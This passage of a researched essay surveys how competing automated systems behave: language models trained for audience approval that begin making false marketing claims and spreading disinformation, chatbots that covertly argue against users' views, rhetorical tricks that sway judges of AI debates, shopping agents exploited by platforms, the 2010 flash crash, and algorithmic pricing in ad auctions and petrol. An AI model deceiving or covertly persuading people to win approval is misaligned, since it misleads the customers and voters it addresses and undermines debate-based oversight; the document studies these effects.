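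The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which sound more dramatic than absolute ones, and in two of its three pairings the gain and the harm come from different training runs. The 6.3 per cent gain in sales comes from rejection fine-tuning, while the 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing comes from text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain with Qwen's harms. Only the social media figures, a 7.5 per cent gain and 188.6 per cent more disinformation, come from the same model and method. The rise in disinformation is also large in absolute terms, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49.

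The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing is much weaker evidence. It amounts to three or four extra pitches in 1,024 and appeared in only one of three repetitions of GPT-4o's check. In the other two, the rate was the same before and after training. El and Zou also repeated the whole experiment with personas defined by age, sex, education and income instead of biographies. With that audience, Llama's misrepresentation rose by 47 per cent and was higher in every repetition. Populism also rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe advice became slightly rarer.

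Both drafts in this training come from the same model, and the opponent in the final test is the untrained version, so no rival adapts to another. A shop with no competitors could follow the same procedure by testing two versions of every advertisement. The experiment therefore shows what optimizing for approval does to a model, and competition is relevant only as a reason for companies to do it.

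Llama's two trained versions beat the original at sales by 6.3 and 5.9 points, but were only half a point apart when they competed against each other. This hints that if both sellers train their models, most of the advantage disappears, while any extra false claims remain in both pitches. El and Zou did not test whether training the models further against each other would make the claims worse.

### What a simulated audience can show

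El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), compared with 55.9 per cent for the simulated audience earlier. A simulated audience can predict quite well which wording people will like, at least for this model and task.

The human test doesn't show that people rewarded deception. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6 per cent of the trained model's pitches as misleading. Even if those pitches had won every vote, they would have added at most 1.3 points to the win rate, so most of the 6.2-point gain among people must have come from something else. The false claims look more like a by-product of learning to write attractive copy. If so, a company might be able to remove them without losing many sales.

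The simulated customers also can't look up a product, return it or remember who misled them. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabrications. According to *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), simulated opinion change is even less reliable. That study paired each human participant with a simulated copy that had the same initial opinion and personality profile, then showed both the same messages from other participants.

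### An agent that remembers who exaggerated

An AI shopping agent could keep the records that the audience in El and Zou's study lacked. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which a shopper's agent sends a request to six platforms. Each platform offers one item and explains why it fits the request. The agent ranks the best three, and the shopper buys one of them or nothing. The requests are based on real Amazon purchase histories, and one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plays every role.

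Two of the platforms stress evidence and limitations, two give a balanced account, and two exaggerate. The last two use confident, selectively positive language and may play down flaws, but they don't invent product features. They made a third of the offers, but when the agent kept no record of past outcomes, they took 73 to 78 per cent of the top-ranked positions, depending on the type of product.

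In the other version, the agent's software compares the platform's explanation with the shopper's simulated review after each purchase and records whether the claims were accurate. A platform can lose standing for hiding a serious flaw, but does not necessarily lose it when the shopper encounters a flaw the platform admitted. The agent consults up to ten recent records per platform when it ranks new offers. The exaggerators' share of top positions then fell to between 36 and 41 per cent, close to their share of the offers, although the agent was not told which platforms exaggerated.

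Keeping records improved shoppers' purchases less than it improved the rankings, because shoppers see all three items and don't have to buy the first. Hong and colleagues measured how often a simulated shopper bought the item that the real customer had bought and rated highly. Keeping records raised that rate by 5.8 percentage points.

When every platform exaggerated, about 10 percentage points more requests ended in a purchase than when every platform was strict. A platform that optimized only for sales could therefore learn to exaggerate, but the platforms in this experiment could not learn, because the researchers assigned their styles. If a learning platform dealt with an agent that keeps records, it might become more honest, or it might earn a good reputation and then abuse it. Zheng and colleagues' theory of such records offers people no protection against that abuse.

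Increasing the number of platforms beyond six did not help shoppers either. With 24 platforms instead of six, the right item was among the offers about 8 percentage points more often, but shoppers bought it about 13 points less often. The agent still had only three places to fill, and competing offers had increased faster than offers of the right item.

### A platform and its sellers exploit the same agent

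Unlike the rival platforms in Hong and colleagues' market, a platform and its sellers do not compete with each other, because the platform controls the order of the products and the sellers control the descriptions. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a platform and sellers that learn separately to profit from an AI shopping agent's biases. "Vertical" refers to their different levels in the supply chain.

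The agent is a formula, not a working language model. It scores each product by

score = quality term − price term + bias

and usually picks one with a high score. The bias term is larger for products near the top of the list, for those with a badge such as "Amazon's Choice", and for those with a manipulated description. Manipulation counts for more in a prominent position. Affonso based the size of these biases on tests of real models, including one in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of a list 77 per cent of the time.

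The platform decides how much weight its ranking gives to sellers' payments rather than quality, and it also controls badges and decoy products. Six sellers, whose products range from good to poor, each choose how much to pay and how aggressively to manipulate their descriptions. Everyone except the agent uses Q-learning. Affonso measured consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price, and averaged it over 100 runs:

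| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ranking by quality, no manipulation) | 0.303 | |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Consumers lose 37.1 per cent, which is 19.7 points more than the 17.4 per cent (27.0 − 9.6) they would lose if the two effects added up.

This happens because the sellers' effect changes direction. When the platform ranks products by quality, better products get the prominent positions. Their sellers also earn higher margins and can afford more manipulation, so manipulation steers the agent towards good products and shoppers gain 9.6 per cent. Once the platform has learned to sell prominent positions, sellers of poor products can buy them, and manipulation makes those positions more effective. The sellers' learning then increases the loss from 27.0 to 37.1 per cent. The extra 19.7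 points therefore consist of the lost 9.6-point gain and 10.1 points of new harm. The share of sales that went to the worst product rose from 5.5 to 18.6 per cent.

Affonso also fixed the weight that the ranking gave to payments and let only the sellers learn. At every weight tested from zero to two thirds, the sellers' learning raised consumer surplus by 7 to 9 per cent. At a weight of one, where payments alone decided the ranking, it reduced consumer surplus by 69 per cent. Affonso calls this an effectively binary switch, but the experiment tested no weights between two thirds and one, so the change may be more gradual.

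"Collusion" is a loose name for this behaviour, because neither side responds to the other's strategy and each would exploit the agent whatever the other did. In the pricing experiments, by contrast, sellers could keep prices high by threatening to punish undercutting. Here the two sides have no understanding to break up, but changing the ranking or the agent would help. The effect disappears when all the agent's biases are removed, and the preference for products at the top of the list causes most of the harm by itself.

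A real agent's developer might well correct such a bias once platforms began to exploit it, but the simulated agent never changes. Until then, the damage could spread widely, because millions of people who delegate to the same agent all share its weaknesses, a monoculture risk that is lower when human shoppers with different weaknesses choose for themselves.

### When people hear both sides

Apparently no published experiment has had rival AI persuaders compete for the same people's votes, political opinions or purchases. A good test would randomly assign people to one persuader, its opponent, both or neither, to compare the joint effect with the separate ones. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar format, in which 480 people talked with an AI persuader. In some conditions a second AI agent objected to the persuader's arguments, but it was not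 competing for the audience.

In the main political experiments, each person hears one AI persuader, so the results don't show whether two equally good chatbots on opposite sides would leave people where they started. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that, before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects on British policy issues. In conversations that the researchers later followed up, AI systems moved people by 12.9 points, compared with 7.3 points for human persuaders.

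The nearest evidence comes from experiments on *debate*, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19, either after a debate or after talking to one AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, did much the same with little-known scientific and technological developments, in a set of experiments with 507 people. The share of correct answers changed as follows:

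| Experiment | Two opposing AIs | One AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

When a lone adviser in Rahman and colleagues' study argued for a false answer to people who had started with the right one, about half gave up the right answer. People with mainstream views on COVID-19 switched from right to wrong in 22.9 per cent of sessions with one adviser, but in only 8.6 per cent of debates. People still changed their answers in about a quarter of debates, on balance towards the truth, so the opposing messages did not just cancel out.

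Carro and colleagues' result is less certain than it looks. The debate group's starting score was below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve by chance. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could easily happen by chance with roughly a hundred people in each group.

Rhetorical tricks can also sway people who judge AI debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an argument designed to fix a first impression. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average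 trick may have a smaller effect. In no debate did both sides use tricks, so the study doesn't show whether the tricks would cancel out.

A debate about facts gives the truthful side an advantage that a contest between two brands or two parties may not. It also requires each side to answer the other. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how inaccurate a persuader's claims were and whether people felt lied to. An opponent in a debate can point out false claims, which an advertisement in another app usually doesn't do.

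Competing persuaders may also differ in strength. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasiveness was closely correlated with the number of checkable claims in a conversation. When they limited an AI system to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims instead of 37 and its effect fell by about 4 points. A campaign with a weaker system might therefore offset only part of its rival's influence. If both sides rent the same model, its supplier could still favour one of them by deciding which positions the model will argue for.

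Political scientists studied competing messages long before chatbots existed. Dennis Chong and James Druckman's *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) tested different ways of presenting, or framing, two policy issues. The effects depended more on the qualities of the frames than on how often people encountered them, so opposing messages do not necessarily cancel out when people see them equally often. Chong and Druckman's *Counter-Framing Effects* found that people who are motivated to form a strong opinion from the first message tend to defend it against a later reply.

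An AI's arguments have a less lasting effect on most listeners. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 after five to ten months. A rival AI that arrives months later may therefore have little to reverse, and whichever AI spoke to people more recently or more often could have the advantage.

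Competing AI systems also have to reach the same person. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever a conversation gave it an opportunity. After eight weeks, these people's attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. The chatbot mentioned the subject in only 3.4 per cent of conversations. People also rated it as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it, which would matter more if they could switch to a rival chatbot.

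Suppose people used two such chatbots, one arguing for basic income and one against. In the experiment, the subject came up at least once for 65 per cent of people using the chatbot in favour and 56 per cent of those using the one against. If these chances were independent, 36 per cent of people would hear about basic income from both chatbots, 48 per cent from only one, and the rest from neither. In practice, people who often discuss money or work would be more likely to hear from both. But many people would still hear only one side, with no opposing message to offset it.

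## The trading record: the 2010 flash crash and AI agents since

An exchange records every trade that rival programs make in one market, whereas the records of what rival chatbots told the same person are separate and hard to combine. The trading records from 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered in about half an hour, show how trading programs from many firms can fail together.

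### Thirty-six minutes in May

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The E-mini trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic system, where traders can see how many contracts other traders want to buy or sell near the current price, but not who those traders are. Worries about European debt had already unsettled the market that day.

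The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote those findings at length. CME Group, the exchange's owner, gives more detail on the last half-second of the fall in an account on the SEC's website. In Eastern time, the afternoon went as follows:

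| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 of them while the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Waiting orders to buy are down to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. The price drops 12.75 points in about half a second, and the exchange's software halts trading |
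| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies and soon begins to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to where it was before the fall |

The fund company was protecting shares it already owned against a fall. Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. It sent more sell orders as volume rose, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). High volume usually means that a market can absorb more selling, but here much of it came from fast trading programs that had bought contracts and were selling them on to each other. If two such programs trade the same 100 contracts between them ten times, volume rises by 1,000 without any new buyer, and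 the fund's program sells another 90. Traders call this circular trading the "hot potato" effect, and the CFTC's chairman drew attention to it after the crash, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*.

The fall spread to the stock market through arbitrageurs, traders who bought the cheap E-mini and at the same time sold the shares it represents. It also set off *stop orders*, instructions to sell once a price drops to a set level. Stop orders for about 400 contracts drove the E-mini down its last 6 points in 5 milliseconds. In individual shares, there were hardly any buyers for ordinary investors' stop orders, so these orders pushed prices down further even after the E-mini had begun to recover.

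During the five-second halt, traders could enter and cancel orders but not trade. This kept sales from lowering the price and triggering more stop orders, and it gave buyers time to return.

### What the account records could settle

Kirilenko and his colleagues had a record of every trade in the contract for that day and the three days before, with an account number for both buyer and seller. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. Two of the groups bought and sold all day while holding very little: the 16 most active accounts, which they called High Frequency Traders, and about 190 slower Market Makers. The High Frequency Traders alone accounted for 34 per cent of trading volume on the earlier days and 29 per cent on the day of the crash.

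Fast traders and market makers trade a lot but can't absorb much selling. The fast traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500. Between 2:32 and the halt, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Arbitrageurs and similar traders bought most of the difference. Shortly before the halt, the fast traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further.

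The fast traders do not seem to have changed their behaviour, however. Kirilenko and colleagues measured how these traders' holdings moved with the price from one second to the next, and found no significant difference between the fall and normal trading. They did find a significant difference for the market makers, and some market-maker accounts did not trade at all that day. The test used 13 minutes of data, so it could have missed a small change in the fast traders' behaviour, although it did detect the change in the market makers'.

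In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) wrote that fast traders appeared to have made the fall worse. Both findings can be true, because buying and reselling within seconds does little harm when someone else wants to buy but adds to a fall when nobody does. An auditor checking each of the 16 accounts for unusual behaviour would probably have found none.

The data also contain only completed trades, so they can't show the effect of cancelled orders. And because prices and holdings influence each other, Kirilenko and colleagues make no claim about which caused which.

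### The seller, the spoofer and the missing buyers

News reports identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a US fund company, but critics doubted that one sale could explain the crash. In *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, Varma (2010) found many impressive graphs in the regulators' report but few convincing explanations. Euromoney asked why the regulators had not named whoever sold 3,000 contracts just as buy orders ran out.

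Volume is a poor measure of the fund company's role, since contracts that fast traders pass around add to volume without adding to net selling. The company's program aimed for only 9 per cent of volume, but its 35,000 contracts nearly equal the 33,944 by which long-term selling exceeded long-term buying. Without the program, and if everyone else had acted the same, long-term buying and selling would have roughly balanced. That is good evidence that the sale was the main source of selling pressure, though not that it would have caused a crash on a calmer day. The regulators limited their conclusion to "stressed market conditions".

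In April 2015, police arrested Navinder Sarao, a London trader. Sarao had engaged in *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade. His program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price, where nobody would accept them. Every program that read the order book still counted them as supply, which lowered the price, and he could then buy more cheaply. The CFTC (2016) found that on the day of the crash these orders were worth between $170 million and over $200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders. His program modified them more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded.

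Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and admitted gains of at least $12.8 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. Its summary of his admissions covers January 2009 to April 2014 and does not mention the crash. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, as Bloomberg News reported in *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing*. He had already spent four months in a London jail.

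The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao contributed to the order imbalance that led to the crash, and he admitted the agency's allegations in a civil settlement. Because the case was settled, the evidence was not tested at trial. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, a legal commentary, objects that Sarao did the same thing thousands of times, so his conduct that day was habitual and did not cause the crash. This shows that spoofing was not enough by itself to crash the market, but it may still have contributed in combination with other conditions that day.

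A better objection is that Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, more than five minutes before the steepest part of the fall. The orders could have contributed to that part only through their earlier effects, such as discouraging buyers. Testing this would require a record of every order, including cancelled ones, and a way to work out how other programs would have traded without the false orders.

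Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". The market's structure matters in any version of events, because nobody in the E-mini had a duty to keep buying, the busiest traders could hold only a small fraction of what the fund company wanted to sell, and arbitrage spread the fall to shares within minutes. The most plausible account is that a large sale exhausted demand in a market with few committed buyers, and spoofing may have made those buyers scarcer.

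### Speed without interaction

On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. According to Chiodo and Müller, a technician had forgotten to copy new code to one of the firm's servers. The system therefore failed to record when orders were complete and kept resending them. The loss wiped out three quarters of the firm's equity value, and another company bought Knight later that year.

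The loop at Knight ran entirely inside one firm, although writers often mention Knight alongside the flash crash because both were fast and automated. Knight's server would have repeated its orders whoever was on the other side, so a test of its software alone, against recorded prices, could have revealed the fault. The same test of the fund company's program would not have shown fast traders reselling its contracts to each other, because recorded trades don't react to a new seller.

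In 2013, Neil Johnson and co-authors linked a rise in extreme price movements lasting less than a second to the onset of the 2008 financial crisis. In a passage that Chiodo and Müller quote, they called these movements consistent with "an emerging ecology of competitive machines featuring 'crowds' of predatory algorithms".

No person can respond to a fall that takes 5 milliseconds, so the claim about speed is sound. The account records also give some support to the word "predatory". On the days before the crash, fast traders made 34 per cent of the purchases that accepted another trader's waiting offer, but 58 per cent of the last such purchases before the price rose. This fits a strategy of buying from slower traders who have not yet updated their prices.

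The rest of the claim is weaker. A financial crisis makes prices more volatile at every timescale, so brief extreme movements would have become more common in 2008 whether or not the programs were interacting in new ways. We also can't tell from prices alone whether a movement came from many algorithms or from one large order in a market with few buyers. In the last 5 milliseconds of the E-mini's fall, the selling came from stop orders, which are among the simplest trading rules. Fast traders were buying from slower ones on the calm days too.

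### Millions of clients and about two opinions

AI agents now give investment advice and can carry it out. In a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, 62 per cent said they used AI tools for investment decisions. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites this survey and models what could happen if such agents managed the savings of millions of households. The simulated agents are sets of rules, not working language models. Each one checks its client's risk daily and on some days also forms a new view of 20 large US shares. Their combined trades move prices.

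If many agents share a few language models, their opinions overlap. Kohli calculates how many fully independent investors would show the same amount of agreement:

effective number = 1 / ((1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)H))

h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from clients' own circumstances, and ρ is the share of the remaining variation that all AI models have in common. Kohli sets h at 0.4 and ρ at 0.48. H, the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares, measures how concentrated the supply of models is. It was 0.66 in September 2026, when one company had 80.5 per cent of worldwide chatbot use. These values give an effective number of 2.0, however many clients there are. An unlimited number of equally small providers would bring H to zero but raise the effective number only to 3.5, because their models would still have much in common.

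Kohli takes the value of ρ from an experiment in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. More capable models behaved more alike, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Agents can also set off each other's sales. Suppose a price fall of 2 per cent leads agents to sell, and their sales lower the price by another 1 per cent, which leads to sales worth a further 0.5 per cent, and so on. The total fall approaches 4 per cent. In general,

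total fall = first fall / (1 − κ)

where κ is the size of each round relative to the one before, here 0.5. It rises with the agents' share of the market and with how much they sell after a given loss. At κ = 1 the fall would never stop.

The full simulation never came close to that point. It assumes that each additional sale moves the price less than the one before, as studies of real markets have found, so cascades fade. Even when Kohli dropped this assumption, gave every agent an automatic risk rule and put 20 per cent of the market under their control, the estimated κ reached only 0.06. On average, the agents barely react to each other's sales, and they sell together mainly because they all respond to the same outside turbulence.

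Still, the combined effect is considerable. If agents manage 5 per cent of the market, their trading lowers the index by at least 1.4 per cent in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods. In Kohli's comparisons, this is about 1.5 to 1.9 times the effect of automated advisers with the same views that review each client only once a month, though the margin of error is wide. Ordinary volatility hardly changes, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss this effect.

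Kohli then tested remedies on this market:

| Remedy | Change in extreme market-wide selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | about 0% |
| Much more personalized views | +6% |
| Heavy random noise in each agent's views | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Limiting the agents' total daily trading when it becomes too large | −35% |
| Giving clients different risk rules | −52% |
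| The last three together | −63% |

Using models from more providers doesn't help, because an agent's opinion about shares mostly moves money from one share to another. Selling across the whole market comes from the agents' risk rules. Half of the agents cut their holdings when volatility exceeds a target, and three in ten halve them after a loss of 15 per cent. Each rule protects the agent's own client but does damage when so many agents apply it at the same time. Similarly, in the pricing simulations, differences in sellers' patience and data weakened coordination more reliably than using models from different providers did.

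Diversity among providers protects against an error in one company's model. When Kohli fed false bad news to a provider that served 80 per cent of clients, the index fell by up to 1.05 per cent. When the provider was one of ten with equal shares of clients, the index fell by 0.19 per cent.

In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents with 10 per cent of the market deepened a fall of 39.7 per cent by 8.6 percentage points. The combined remedies cut the extra fall to about 2.5 points, though the margin of error was as large as that figure. In a replay of the slower 2008 decline, the same agents made the fall slightly smaller because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

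The remedies' combined effect stayed between 59 and 70 per cent under 14 alternative assumptions, but every version of the model includes other investors only as a formula for how prices respond. Nobody in the model looks for bargains after a fall or, like Sarao, learns to exploit the agents' rules.

Kohli notes that data on trading by AI agents do not yet exist at scale, which makes it hard to tell whether the agents have already caused a market event. Investigators would need to know which accounts the agents controlled and what prompted each trade. The E-mini records identified accounts but not the software behind them. Even with those records, regulators took almost five months to explain the flash crash, and nearly five years passed before Sarao's arrest. If AI agents were involved in an event in 2025 or 2026, an official finding could therefore come long afterward.

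### From prices to attention

Feeds and chatbots change people's habits over weeks or months, which leaves far more time to intervene than a trading program does. But slow changes are harder to trace to a cause. If a teenager's attention span is shorter after a year on four apps, there are many more possible explanations than for a fall of 12.75 points in half a second.

Traders also watch the same price. This links their programs tightly but helps correct mistakes, because anyone who thinks the price is too low can profit by buying. A video app and a game that compete for a person's evening have no shared price. A sudden collapse across many apps is therefore less likely, but if several apps gradually wear down people's patience, no arbitrageur profits from restoring it.

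The flash crash happened at a known time, so anyone could compare prices at 2:45 with prices at 2:30. Researchers seldom have such a baseline for people's beliefs and habits, unless they happened to be measuring them when an app arrived or disappeared.

The fast traders' unchanged behaviour is more relevant to feeds, because it shows that checking each system for unusual behaviour can miss a joint failure. The difference between systems reacting to one another and systems reacting to the same thing is also more relevant. If five feeds all promote whatever keeps people watching, one frightening video can fill all five even if none of them affects the others. Kohli's results suggest that replacing one of the five with another company's feed would then do little, unless the new feed also ranked videos by a different rule.

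## The bidding and pricing record: advertising auctions, petrol stations and rents

Search engines sell people's attention when they place one advertisement above another, and programs have placed some of the bids for it since the early 2000s. The bids from those years survive, so researchers can follow rival programs' bids cent by cent. In petrol, online shopping and rented housing, the people affected pay the programs' prices themselves.

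### Bids that climb and collapse

Overture, which Yahoo acquired in 2003, sold advertising space next to search results, keyword by keyword. It generally ran a *first-price* auction, in which an advertiser paid its own bid for each click on its advertisement. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, studied all the bids in 1,000 of Overture's top markets between June 2002 and June 2003.

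In an example with two advertisers, a click is worth 60 cents to the first and 80 cents to the second, and the minimum bid is 5 cents.

1. The first advertiser bids 60 cents, and the second takes the top place with 61.
2. The first can't beat that without losing money. It will come second whatever it bids, so it drops to 5 cents.
3. The second is now paying 61 cents for a place it could hold with 6, so it drops to 6.
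4. The first bids 7 cents, the second bids 8, and they climb until the first reaches its limit again and drops out.

Overture offered an autobidder that raised a bid one cent at a time, up to the advertiser's maximum, and lowered it whenever it could do so without losing the ad's place. When two advertisers used autobidders on the same keyword, their bids formed a sawtooth of slow rises and sudden drops. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this pattern for most keywords and in most periods.

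The payment rule caused the drops. An advertiser that pays its own bid wastes money whenever it bids more than a cent above its rival, so it cuts its bid. The cut gives the rival another chance at the top place. In a *second-price* auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid. The second advertiser would then pay 5 cents in step 3 whether it bid 61 cents or 6 cents, so it would have no reason to lower its bid.

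The rule also affects the search engine's income. With only one ad position for sale, the winning bid in the example averages about 32.5 cents over a cycle, whereas the winner of a second-price auction pays 60 cents every time if both advertisers bid their true values.

Real auctions sell several places at once, so Edelman and Ostrovsky compared Overture's revenue with an estimate for a more elaborate rule, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction. It charges each advertiser for the value its presence takes from the others, which makes honest bidding the best strategy. They estimate that VCG would have raised revenue by 7 to 9 per cent for keywords with ten or more bidders on average, but lowered it by roughly a quarter to a third across all keywords. They consider the crowded keywords a better guide, because markets were getting more crowded, and their method probably underestimates what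 clicks were worth. It is still unclear whether Overture earned less overall than it would have under VCG.

The instability is clear, and because of it the advertiser who valued the top place most held it only about half the time. If advertisers with more relevant sites tend to pay more per click, people searching also saw a less relevant advertisement first about half the time. The harm per search is small, and nobody has measured it.

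Google and Yahoo later used rules based on the second-price auction, but these did not make every market stable. In spring 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top advertisement for ten keywords about every seven minutes. The median time before it changed was 14 minutes on both search engines. On Yahoo, two websites competing for people who searched for "mesothelioma", a cancer linked to asbestos, swapped places 14 times in under three hours. The researchers could not see the bids this time, so they could not rule out a technical cause. *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising*, a later study that had bidding records, found evidence of cycles on two leading search engines. In its model, cycles can occur under either payment rule.

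When an auction sells several ad slots, an advertiser may prefer a slightly worse slot at a much lower price, so its best bid depends on its rivals' bids. The effect of the payment rule also depends on the bidding software. In Paes Leme and colleagues' models, autobidders' bids settled when winners paid their own bids but could cycle when winners paid the runner-up's bid, because the software pursued a target return and did not look for cheaper ways to hold a slot.

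### One agency for several rivals

Many advertisers hire a marketing agency to bid for them, and one agency may work for several competitors. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) analyses mathematically how this can lead to collusive bidding.

Suppose three shops compete for one place in a second-price auction, and a click is worth 80 cents to the first, 60 to the second and 20 to the third. If each bids for itself, the first shop wins and pays 60 cents. If one agency represents the first two, it can have the second shop bid next to nothing. The first shop still wins but pays only 20 cents, and the second loses nothing because it would not have won anyway.

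Decarolis and colleagues show that agencies bidding for several advertisers can reduce both an auction's revenue and its efficiency, so ad slots don't always go to the advertisers who value them most. This holds under both the second-price rule that search engines use and the VCG rule that Facebook uses. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) also reports field evidence from a 2019 study by Decarolis and Rovigatti, which found that these shared agencies lowered prices for advertisers at the platform's expense.

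This coordination isn't tacit, because a single agency decides both bids. The platform bears the direct cost. People who see the advertisements may notice nothing, since in the example the same shop wins either way.

### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting

Assad and colleagues studied petrol prices in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time so that drivers can find cheap fuel. Rival stations' programs can use the same information. The researchers had every German station's prices from January 2016 to December 2018.

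They did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from how often a station changed its price each day, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behaviour shifted most sharply. If at least two of these shifts fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 30 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in mid-2017.

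Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, such as having a better manager. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, and its decision should not depend on conditions at any one of them. They then compared margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, treating stations in the same postal code as one market:

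| Market | Adopters | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| One station | that station | no significant change |
| Two or more stations | an adopting station, on average | +0.9 cents a litre |
| Two stations | one | no change |
| Two stations | both | +3.2 cents a litre (38%) |

The first row matters because software could also raise profits by better predicting demand or wholesale costs. Stations without local rivals would benefit from that too, but their average margin did not rise, and their highest prices fell. The software therefore seems to have raised margins by weakening competition.

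When both stations in a pair had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to cut its price immediately after its rival did, but no more likely to follow an increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. This resembles the punishment that Calvano and colleagues found in simulated markets, although researchers could not test for it directly by forcing a German station to cut its price and observing its rival's response.

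Margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the pricing software. Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the programs were learning to coordinate. If so, they probably didn't learn from live prices alone, because learning programs in simulations would have needed decades to do that. Developers say they first train the software on past data, which would shorten the process. The delay could also have a different cause, such as a 2018 policy change at the adopting brands.

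The main doubt about the study is that nobody observed adoption directly. A brand's headquarters might have told its stations to change prices more often and respond to rivals faster without buying any new software. The statistical test would count those stations as adopters, and predicting adoption from the brand would not correct the mistake. The results would then still show that a new way of setting prices weakened competition, but not that the programs had learned to weaken it.

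The number of adopters also depends on the test. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarize a later version of the study, which identified adopters by four kinds of behaviour, including responses to crude oil prices and local weather. It classified only about 20 per cent of stations as adopters and put the average rise in margins at 15 per cent, up from 9 per cent in the 2021 version. The central finding changed little. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent when all of them had adopted. The published version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), found no increase when only some had.

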